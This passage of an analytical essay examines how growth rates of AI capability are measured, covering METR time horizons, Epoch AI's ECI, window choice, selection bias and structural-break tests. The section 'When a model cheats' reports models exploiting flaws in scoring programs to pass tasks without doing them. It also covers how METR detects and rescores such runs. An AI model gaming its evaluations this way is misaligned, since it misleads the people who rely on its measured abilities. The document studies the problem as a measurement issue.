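| 1 year | 0.71 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 years | 0.09 | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| 6 years | 0.05 | 2.15 | 2.52 |

One year after the true growth rate doubles, the rate measured over a six-year window has risen by only 7%, and it takes three years to rise by 50%. The small standard error does not indicate this lag, because it measures how precisely the data determine the average slope, even if the series never grew at that rate for long.

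METR's series shows a similar pattern. The doubling time measured since 2019 changed little between the original paper and the January 2026 table, from 207 days to 196, although growth since 2024 was more than twice as fast. METR could therefore report that growth during 2025 was consistent with the historical trend while its shorter windows pointed to an acceleration. The long window is suited to measuring the average pace of the past six years, but it is slow to show a recent change.

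### The pull of the first and last points

The first and last points in a window influence the slope most because they are furthest from the average date. If one model's horizon is a doubling too high, the slope changes by (tᵢ − t̄)/Σ(t − t̄)². In a two-year window with twelve models, one every two months, that error in the newest model raises the measured rate by 0.23 doublings a year, while the same error in a model near the middle changes it by only 0.02. In a one-year window with six models, the same error in the newest model adds 0.86 doublings a year.

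The newest point is usually the least certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and the best models now complete most of the long ones. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks whose text is public. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. METR thought those results were probably legitimate and took the difference as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. With all tasks included, the doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is 59 days. If Opus 4.5 stays at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 gets the lower figure, it is 137 days.

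Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that the estimate for Opus 4.6 contributed heavily to the impression that progress is accelerating, and that the acceleration might be a statistical artefact. This is a good objection to any claim that relies on the last few months of the chart. It is a weaker objection to the growth rate since 2024, which METR had already measured before Opus 4.6 came out.

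Errors at the start and end of a period can also bias the growth rate in the same direction. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made the fitted success curves too shallow. This tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making the measured trend steeper. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Errors in human completion times could also tilt the measured trend. METR had measured these times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In its note on limitations, METR warns that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The direction of the error is unclear. The longest estimates in a noisy set tend to be too long, which would inflate the newest horizons. But where METR did time people, it counted only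 successful attempts, which Kwa and colleagues think may make long tasks look shorter than they are and so understate progress.

Errors in the first points matter just as much. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found a doubling time of around 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, half the 143 days from their own tasks. The benchmark's annotators had probably underestimated how long the easiest problems take. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to problems in the under-15-minute group, but four of these problems took their testers between 8 and 84 minutes. This lowered the weakest models' horizons most, which made the trend line steeper. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified.

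A long window reduces these effects without removing them. METR argues in its note that it doesn't matter whether the horizon of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 was half a second or three seconds, because the slope would be about the same. A line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would have a doubling time of 163 days if the horizon was half a second and 196 days if it was three seconds. The least-squares line moves less, because it also uses the models in between. Still, a difference of 10% or 20% is similar to the acceleration that the original paper discussed, though it is small compared with the gap between 196 days and 89.

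### Choosing the start date after seeing the curve

People usually choose a start date after looking at the chart, and they tend to pick the point where it seems to bend. This biases the result even if every calculation is correct. Suppose growth is steady at two doublings a year, with the scatter assumed above, and an analyst measures six separate years. The fastest year will show about 2.9 doublings on average, a doubling time of 126 days instead of 182. The chance that at least one year passes a one-sided test for faster growth at the 5% level is 26%. Windows that all end today overlap, so trying several start dates gives fewer independent chances than measuring six separate years, but the steepest window is still probably steep partly by chance.

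A similar problem arises when someone picks a model to test because it is far from the trend. Kwa and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the trend had not changed. That is strong evidence if o3 was chosen in advance, but if it was chosen as the most extreme of twelve models, the chance of a p-value that low is about 7%. The strength of the evidence is probably between these two cases, because o3 was among the newest models and there was a reason to test it.

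Adding o3 also changed the comparison between periods. In the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. In the revised version, which includes o3, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than the rate since 2019. Both differences were within the margin of error, but a reader could have taken the first as evidence of a steady trend and the second as the start of an acceleration.

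Overlapping windows can make weak evidence look stronger. METR's growth rates since 2019, 2023 and 2024 all use the models of 2024 and 2025, so they are not three independent measurements. Charts that move a one-year window forward a month at a time have the same problem. If the readings scatter independently around the trend, the slopes of neighbouring windows have a correlation of about 0.75, so random errors produce smooth waves that look like real periods of fast and slow growth. For windows that overlap by half, the correlation is −0.25. An unusually high reading near the end of one window and the start of the next raises the first slope and lowers the second, so one model that scores high by chance can look like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

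A claim of acceleration also needs an earlier period for comparison, and analysts can choose that period after the fact too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's pace of improvement in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Yet most of that baseline falls within the period classed as fast in the time-horizon series. Both descriptions can be right if growth sped up twice, but each ratio needs to be quoted with its baseline.

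### Plotting the rate against every start date

The simplest protection against a biased choice of window is to fix it before the data arrive. Anthropic did this for the baseline in its safety threshold, which it set as 2018 to 2024. Fixing the window is harder for an existing series because everyone has already seen the curve. In that case, an analyst can keep the end date fixed, calculate the growth rate from every possible start date, and plot all the results with their standard errors.

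The table below gives a rough version using METR's January 2026 figures. It uses only the first and last model in each window, so it is much more sensitive to errors than a least-squares fit. The last two columns use the lower and upper ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.5.

| First model | Horizon in minutes | Doubling time to Opus 4.5, in days | If Opus 4.5 is at 170 minutes | If Opus 4.5 is at 729 minutes |
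|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 | 151 | 176 | 128 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 | 116 | 135 | 98 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 93 | 110 | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 | 113 | 182 | 76 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 | 158 | 453 | 86 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 | 188 | no growth | 62 |

In the middle column, the doubling time is shortest when the period starts at GPT-4o. For starts in 2025, it lengthens until it is close to the old long-run figure, so someone looking for a slowdown could find one by starting at o3. That would be unwise, because the interval for a single model, shown in the last two columns, is wide enough to allow almost any growth rate over a few months. These intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the growth rate, because errors common to both models cancel when the two are compared.

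The table also shows why a window that opens in 2024 gives such a high growth rate. The best horizon hardly rose between March 2023 and May 2024, and the window leaves out most of this flat period but keeps the climb that followed. If the growth in 2024 and 2025 merely made up for a slow period, the rate since 2023 is a better guide to future growth. But if a lasting change began in 2024, the analyst is right to exclude the flat period because it belongs to the earlier trend. The flat period is itself uncertain, because the two GPT-4 versions had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on METR's older set of tasks.

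With enough data, the shape of the plot helps distinguish these cases. The next table shows the growth rates measured in three invented series without noise. In the first, the rate jumps from two doublings a year to four, two years before the end. In the second, the level jumps fourfold at that same date, and growth continues at two doublings a year. In the third, the rate rises steadily from one doubling a year to four over six years.

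| Start date, in years before the end | Lasting change of slope | One-off jump | Smooth upward curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.52 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.70 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.75 |

All three series give similar growth rates for early start dates. As the start date moves later, the measured rate climbs in each series. If the slope changed permanently, the rate levels off once the start date reaches the change. If there was a jump, the rate falls back to its old value once the window no longer includes the jump. On a smooth curve, it keeps climbing. The series differ most for start dates within the last two years, where the standard error is 0.25 or more. That is small enough to tell a large jump from a doubling of the slope, but it would be hard to tell a smooth curve from a single change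 of slope. Formal breakpoint tests make the same comparison and correct for the search over dates.

METR's least-squares growth rates are 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings a year for periods starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. These rates match only the rising part of such a plot and are consistent with any of the three patterns. An honest summary would give all three rates with their start dates, and a forecast would use the whole range. The same applies to other AI trends, including falling prices.

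### Was there a reason to start in 2024?

A start date is easier to defend if the reason for choosing it is independent of the growth curve. January 1, 2024 is a round date, which limits how finely anyone could have tuned it to the data, but nothing happened in AI development that day to explain a change in the growth rate.

The most plausible cause is the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024 and a smaller one, of 40%, in METR's time horizon to October 2024, and notes that both roughly coincide with this shift. The match is loose, because OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full version in December. April is therefore too early unless similar training methods were already improving other models. An analyst who chose the window based on reasoning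 models alone would start in late 2024. The end-to-end figures from early 2025 onwards are slower than 89 days, which would fit a jump when reasoning models arrived followed by more moderate growth, but those windows are too short to establish this.

Kwa and colleagues first noticed the faster growth when they restricted an exploratory analysis to models from 2024. An independent test of that finding requires models released after the ones they used. The newest model in the first version of their paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. If the horizon had then doubled every 207 days, the long-run rate, it would have reached about 150 minutes by the release of Opus 4.5. At the two rates they had found for 2024 alone, doubling every 143 days and about every three months, it would have reached about 225 and 480 minutes. The long-run prediction falls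 just below METR's interval for Opus 4.5, and both of the faster ones fall inside it.

This is only one comparison, and the starting figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also uncertain. But it supports faster growth, and its start date wasn't chosen afterwards to fit the result. Some forecasts also proved too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about three and a half hours on the revised tasks.

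## Which systems are counted and how well they are measured

Two analysts who use the same scale and dates can still measure different growth rates, because each has to decide which AI systems to plot and how much to trust each score. These decisions matter most at the recent end of a series, because claims of acceleration usually depend on a few models there.

### Record-setters, ordinary releases and single developers

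A frontier series keeps only the models that beat every earlier model. In its ECI data of September 1, 2026, Epoch AI marks 13 reasoning models as record-setters, and a straight line through them rises by 14 points a year. The same table includes scores for well over a hundred other releases. At the end of June in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the best score so far was 130.0, 147.5 and 162.5, so the frontier gained 17.5 points in the first year and 15 in the second. The median model released in the first half of each year scored about 120, 140 and 149, so its gain fell more sharply, from about 20 points to about 9.

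Some of that fall comes from a change in the mix of models. The 2024 group includes small open models such as StarCoder 2 3B, which scores 88, while no model in the 2025 group scores below 127. The disappearance of these weak models raised the median in the first year but not in the second. A frontier series avoids this problem because weak models never enter it. It also suits forecasters who want to know how good the best available AI will be, but it is a poor guide to the models that most people use.

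Whether a trend covers one developer or all of them can matter even more. The next table shows the rise in each developer's best score, in ECI points, from the same Epoch AI data.

| Period | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Best of all developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | 2.6 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| March to August 2026 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

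Anthropic's pace quadrupled between the first two periods and Google's fell sharply in the third, yet the best available model improved at a nearly steady rate. Most of these scores have a 90% interval of two or three points on either side, and a launch a few days earlier or later can move several points of improvement from one period to the next. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable, but Anthropic's rise from 2.6 to 10.5 is hard to attribute to noise. Anthropic was more than five points behind OpenAI in August 2025 and had almost caught up six months later. A company that closes a gap has to improve faster than its rivals for a while, even if the field as a whole improves at a steady rate. A combined series doesn't show one developer's acceleration while another developer holds the lead.

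METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5, set an ECI record in April 2026.

### The best of many noisy scores

A frontier series, which includes only models that set a record score, tends to overstate ability because a positive measurement error makes a model more likely to set a record. A series of all releases doesn't have this bias. Suppose six models come out at two-month intervals and their true ability rises by 2 points each time, from 100 to 110. The measurement errors are +1, −2, +3, −1, −3 and +2 points, which average to zero. The measured scores are then 101, 100, 107, 105, 105 and 112. Only the first, third and sixth models set records, and all three scores are too high, by 2 points on average.

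The bias grows with the number of candidates. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best score among equally good models is too high by an average of 0.56σ with two models, 1.27σ with six, and 1.82σ with 18. If the number of candidates stays the same, the bias raises the whole series without changing its slope. But when developers release more models each year, the bias grows and adds to the slope.

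In the following invented example, all the leading models in a given year have the same true horizon, which doubles twice from one year to the next. The measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling.

| Year | Leading models | True horizon | Typical best measurement | Measured doublings over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 hour | 1.2 hours | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.0 |
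| 3 | 6 | 16 hours | 25 hours | 2.35 |
| 4 | 18 | 64 hours | 120 hours | 2.3 |

Growth seems to speed up by about 17% in year 3, although the true rate never changes. The number of models would have to keep tripling to sustain even this small apparent speedup.

In real series the effect is probably small. Epoch AI's table has about 30 releases from the first half of 2024 and about 40 from the first half of 2026. If the number of serious contenders grew in proportion, the bias rose by only about 0.1σ, which is a fraction of an ECI point. Errors that all models share, such as an easy sample of tasks, don't add to the bias because they don't help one model beat another. More frequent releases are therefore unlikely to explain a doubling of the slope, though they could more plausibly explain a single record that looks too good. Retesting the record-setter on fresh tasks would remove most of that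 error.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Developers finish training a public model some time before people can use it. Suppose models improve by 14 points a year. If developers always wait three months before a release, completion dates and release dates give the same slope. But if they cut the wait from six months to three over a year, that year's releases cover fifteen months of progress. The series based on release dates then rises by 17.5 points, 25% more than usual, even though the pace of research hasn't changed. If the wait grew instead, progress would look slower. An analyst who dates public models by release and unreleased ones by completion also creates a jump, which is 3.5 points if the usual wait is three months.

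Unreleased models became part of the evidence in November 2026, when METR published its review of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Infobae notes that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 when it included the new unreleased models, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published. Outsiders can check a series of public models, although it can miss a recent change inside a company. They can't check the unreleased models in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

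Developers also test several versions of the same model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models. dprkay suspects that each pair comes from one underlying model. If so, the two scores aren't independent measurements of progress, and counting both makes a trend look more certain than it is. When dprkay left out the mid-sized Sonnet models, the data also fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

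### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and Lee gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives a slightly narrower interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

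METR's formula for a model's probability of success, which depends on the model's horizon h and the steepness β of its curve, helps explain these ranges. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). Metavert lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, so β is about 0.6 with natural logarithms. On such a shallow curve, the model should still complete 37% of tasks that take people 30 hours, roughly the length of the longest tasks in METR's set. METR therefore had no group of tasks that the model almost always failed, and little data to determine the curve's shape for long tasks.

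METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took 16 hours, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 46% of them, or about 14. METR makes several attempts at each task, but the repeats add limited information, because models often get the same result each time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If each task amounts to a single yes-or-no result, chance differences in which tasks METR included could easily produce anywhere from 9 to 20 successes. The formula converts 9 successes into a horizon of 3.6 hours and 20 into 44 hours. This calculation ignores the shorter tasks and treats β as known, but its range is about as wide as METR's.

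Adding more long tasks would narrow the range slowly, since halving it on a logarithmic scale takes four times as many tasks. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Long tasks are also expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and one attempt at each of thirty such tasks would cost at least $240,000.

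The "at least 16 hours" figure for Mythos Preview is not a guaranteed minimum, because its interval reaches down to 8.5 hours. Plotting the model at exactly 16 hours puts an artificial ceiling on the series and may produce an apparent slowdown that comes from the test. Leaving out every model above 16 hours is no better, because it removes the strongest models. A sounder method is to treat the value as censored, so that any horizon above 16 hours counts as consistent with the observation, and to allow for the uncertainty around that limit.

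The human task times also contain errors. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. One rough correction for this noise reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would therefore flatten the recent end of the curve by lowering the newest points while leaving the older ones largely unchanged.

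Over the whole series, the doubling time depends less on how human task times are estimated than the individual time horizons do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed a task. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and the measured growth too slow.

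Requiring a higher success rate keeps the estimates further from the limit of what the tasks can measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level and that plenty of room remains at 80%. The choice of level can also change the results considerably. In Metavert's figures, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is twice that of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of two months earlier (12 hours against 5.9), but its 80% horizon is only 6% longer (70 minutes against 66). The growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 56 days for the 50% horizon and a little under five months for the 80% horizon.

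The 80% horizon depends heavily on a model's occasional failures at very easy tasks. METR found that choosing among equally reasonable curves changed the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of two, compared with 1.5 for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is still a useful check on a claim of acceleration, and a claim that holds only at 50% deserves less confidence.

### When a model cheats

A model can pass an automatic test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR rescores any of them. Counting runs with cheating as failures gives the shortest time horizon, leaving them out gives a longer one, and counting them as successes gives the longest.

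For most models, how cheating is scored makes little difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 post gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. METR did not regard the figures as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. OpenAI released the model in July 2026, five months after Opus 4.6. Over those five months, the horizon did not grow at all using the lowest value, doubled every 60 days using the middle value, and doubled about every 34 days using the highest. The two larger values are also far longer than METR's longest tasks, so they depend on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data.

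Leaving out the runs with cheating probably biases the estimated horizon. If a model mostly cheats on tasks that it can't solve honestly, removing those runs removes likely failures and makes the horizon too long. Counting them as failures can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if cheating had been impossible. Applying one rule to every model doesn't fix this, since the bias varies with how much each model cheats.

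### Revised scores

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. The measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new models.

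METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to noise between runs, and less to the software. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker support than it seems because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, none from before 2023. The earliest points in the longer trend therefore still use the old values.

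Mixing values from the two versions can produce very different growth rates. The next table shows this for o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 113 days apart.

| Version used for o3 | Version used for GPT-5 | Horizons in minutes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 94 to 138 | 204 days |
| New | New | 121 to 214 | 137 days |
| Old | New | 94 to 214 | 95 days |
| New | Old | 121 to 138 | about 600 days |

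Only the first two rows are valid comparisons, and even they differ by a third. The other two compare different models on different tests.

The March 2026 correction, which cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, makes a similar error possible within *Time Horizon 1.1*. Comparing the original 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 with the corrected 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 46 days instead of 56.

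ECI scores change more often, because Epoch AI estimates all of them together. New results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of older models tested on it. GPT-4, for example, scores 125.8 in one edition of the index and 126.2 in a later one. Even small revisions can change which models count as the frontier. In the September 2026 data, Opus 4.6 isn't a record-setter because it scores 154.98 and the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.07, but a revision of a tenth of a point could make it one.

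The two anchors of the index also affect how certain each score is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed scores and therefore no interval. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has a 90% interval 2.3 points wide. The interval is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the table, and 9.3 points wide for GPT-4. The scores at the ends of the series are therefore the least certain, and they also have the most influence on the slope.

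Scores can be compared safely when they come from the same edition, the same tasks and the same rule for handling cheating. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, don't belong on a chart with public ECI scores, although it is reasonable to compare how much growth sped up on each. On November 20, 2026, METR published an updated time-horizon chart with tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should raise the longest horizon that can be measured, but results from the new set can extend the old series only if METR has tested enough of the same models on both. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that such longer benchmarks include diagnostic plots of how human time relates to difficulty for AI.

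### Are the tasks a fair sample of real work?

Better statistics won't help if the tasks are a poor guide to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks he could check in METR's main collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. The human completion times come from about three people per task, most of whom METR's staff found through professional contacts. METR paid these testers by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed.

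These objections are serious if a 12-hour horizon is taken to mean that a model can do half of all 12-hour jobs, but most are weaker against a measured acceleration. An error that affects all models equally leaves the growth rate unchanged, so only an error that grows over time could create a false acceleration. Leaked solutions could do this, because newer models train on newer data. When METR left out the tasks it had published, about 15% of the total, most horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell much more, but Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible. The check covers only tasks METR made public, so it does not address Witkin's concern about solutions that exist elsewhere.

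Developers concentrate on the skills METR tests, which is a more direct threat to the trend. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that growth since 2024 looks much faster but warns that this could be an artefact of its tasks, which cover only coding. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. If so, a coding test would measure a real acceleration, but one narrower than "AI progress" suggests.

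Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* challenges the growth rate itself, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Inside OpenAI, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short window, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some progress. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Even so, internal records like these are a better test of the growth rate than another coding benchmark would be.

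METR shares many of these reservations. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the other domains it studied. Its human completion times represent a newcomer to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than someone who knows the work well. METR also found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

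The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgement as well as longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The judgement results show ability at only one date, so METR will need to repeat the tasks on later models to learn how quickly judgement is improving. The update covers only public models, so it can't capture any lead that unreleased models have.

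## Statistical tests and the speed-up of 2024

Several measures of AI capability appear to rise faster after early 2024 than before. Noise can make a straight trend look bent, so researchers test whether a bent line fits the data better than a straight one by more than chance would explain. The tests support a speed-up in 2024 but give much less clear evidence of when it began and what caused it.

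### Fitting a line with a hinge

The simplest model of a change in growth rate is a line with one hinge:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the breakpoint. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. The two parts always meet at τ, so the model can represent a change of slope but not a jump.

If τ is known, ordinary least squares gives a, b and c directly. If it isn't, a computer tries many dates, fits a, b and c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. Epoch AI ran this search on the ECI, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. Out of 5,000 candidate dates, April 8, 2024 fitted best. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

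The table below repeats the search for a few dates, using Epoch AI's 17 record scores.

| Break date | Sum of squared errors | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 237 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1 |
| July 2, 2023 | 190 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 1.91 |
| January 1, 2024 | 151 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 1.93 |
| April 8, 2024 | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| July 1, 2024 | 146 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 1.86 |
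| September 12, 2024 | 159 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 1.85 |
| January 1, 2025 | 183 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 1.87 |

The slope ratio hardly depends on the break date. The errors also change little for break dates between January and July 2024, so the data are stronger evidence that the pace changed than that it changed in any particular month.

The ratio depends much more on where the series begins. The first four record-setters, all from December 2021 to March 2022, score between 104.0 and 118.6, with 90% intervals 18 to 33 points wide. With them included, the best score rose by about 17 points a year up to GPT-4 in March 2023, then by less than one point in the year to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The "before" slope of 8.3 averages these two periods. If the series starts at GPT-4 instead, the best-fitting hinge has a slope of roughly 1 point a year or less before the bend and about 16 after it, but the first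 figure then depends almost entirely on GPT-4's own score. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023, although it says leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. The speed-up appears with either start date, but the ratio is 1.85 only when the early models are included.

### Allowing for the search

For a hinge fixed in advance at April 8, 2024, the slope change of 7.1 points a year is about 3.2 times its standard error. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.007, meaning a change at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the true trend were straight.

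The p-value of 0.007 for Epoch AI's break is too low because the search picked the date that made the bend look strongest. A start date chosen after seeing the chart misleads for the same reason. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so searching 5,000 of them amounts to far fewer than 5,000 separate tests, but still to much more than one. With evenly spaced readings and independent errors, a search over the middle 80% of the period finds a date that passes a 5% test roughly one time in five, even when the trend has no bend. A rough correction raises the p-value to about 0.04, which still favours a bend, though less strongly.

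Economists have studied how to test for a break at an unknown date for decades, and *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the methods. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) provides a standard solution. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every candidate date, usually excluding the first and last 15% of the data, where a few points could create a bend by themselves. The analyst then compares the largest statistic with the values it would take if nothing had changed. The usual tables don't apply, because the break date has no meaning when there is no break. A correction published under the same title (Andrews, 2003) reports that the original thresholds for a test of eight coefficients were too low, so a 5% test gave false alarms 8.4% of the time.

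Andrews also shows that his tests can detect any kind of change in the coefficients, given enough data. This makes them useful when nobody knows what form an acceleration might take. But a smooth upward curve can also produce a significant result, so such a result doesn't show that the trend changed on a single date.

A series may also change slope more than once. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) develops tests for whether a series has breaks and how many, and its theory allows for errors that are correlated over time. Trying every combination of break dates would quickly become slow, so in a companion paper Bai and Perron give a method whose number of least-squares calculations grows only with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks the analyst allows.

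These corrections all rely on large samples, which AI researchers rarely have. Seventeen record-setters are a small sample, and they are not independent because each has to beat the one before, so any p-value from such a series is approximate.

### Charging for extra parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approaches the problem differently. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so BIC rewards closeness of fit and subtracts a penalty for every parameter. For least squares it is usually written with the signs reversed, so that the lower value wins:

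BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of observations, k is the number of fitted parameters and RSS is the sum of squared errors.

In Epoch AI's data, the hinge reduces the sum of squared errors from 237 to 138. With 17 observations, this lowers the first term of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by 17·ln(237/138), or about 9.2. The hinge has two more parameters than the straight line, c and τ, and each adds ln(17), or about 2.8, for a total of 5.7. The hinge's BIC is therefore lower by about 3.5. Epoch AI's rounded values are 47.0 for the hinge and 50.4 for the line. It also reports the Akaike information criterion, which adds only 2 per parameter and favours the hinge by 5.2.

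As an approximation, this difference in BIC means the data are nearly six times as probable under the hinge as under the line. Someone who began with even odds would now give the hinge a probability of about 85%, and someone who began at four to one against the hinge would now give it about 59%.

The result also depends on how heavily BIC penalises the break date, τ. Some versions penalise breaks more than the standard formula does. If the penalty for τ were twice that for an ordinary coefficient, the hinge's lead would shrink from 3.5 to 0.7. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points with replacement 2,000 times, with a typical sample leaving out about six of them. The hinge had a better BIC than the straight line in about 80% of the samples.

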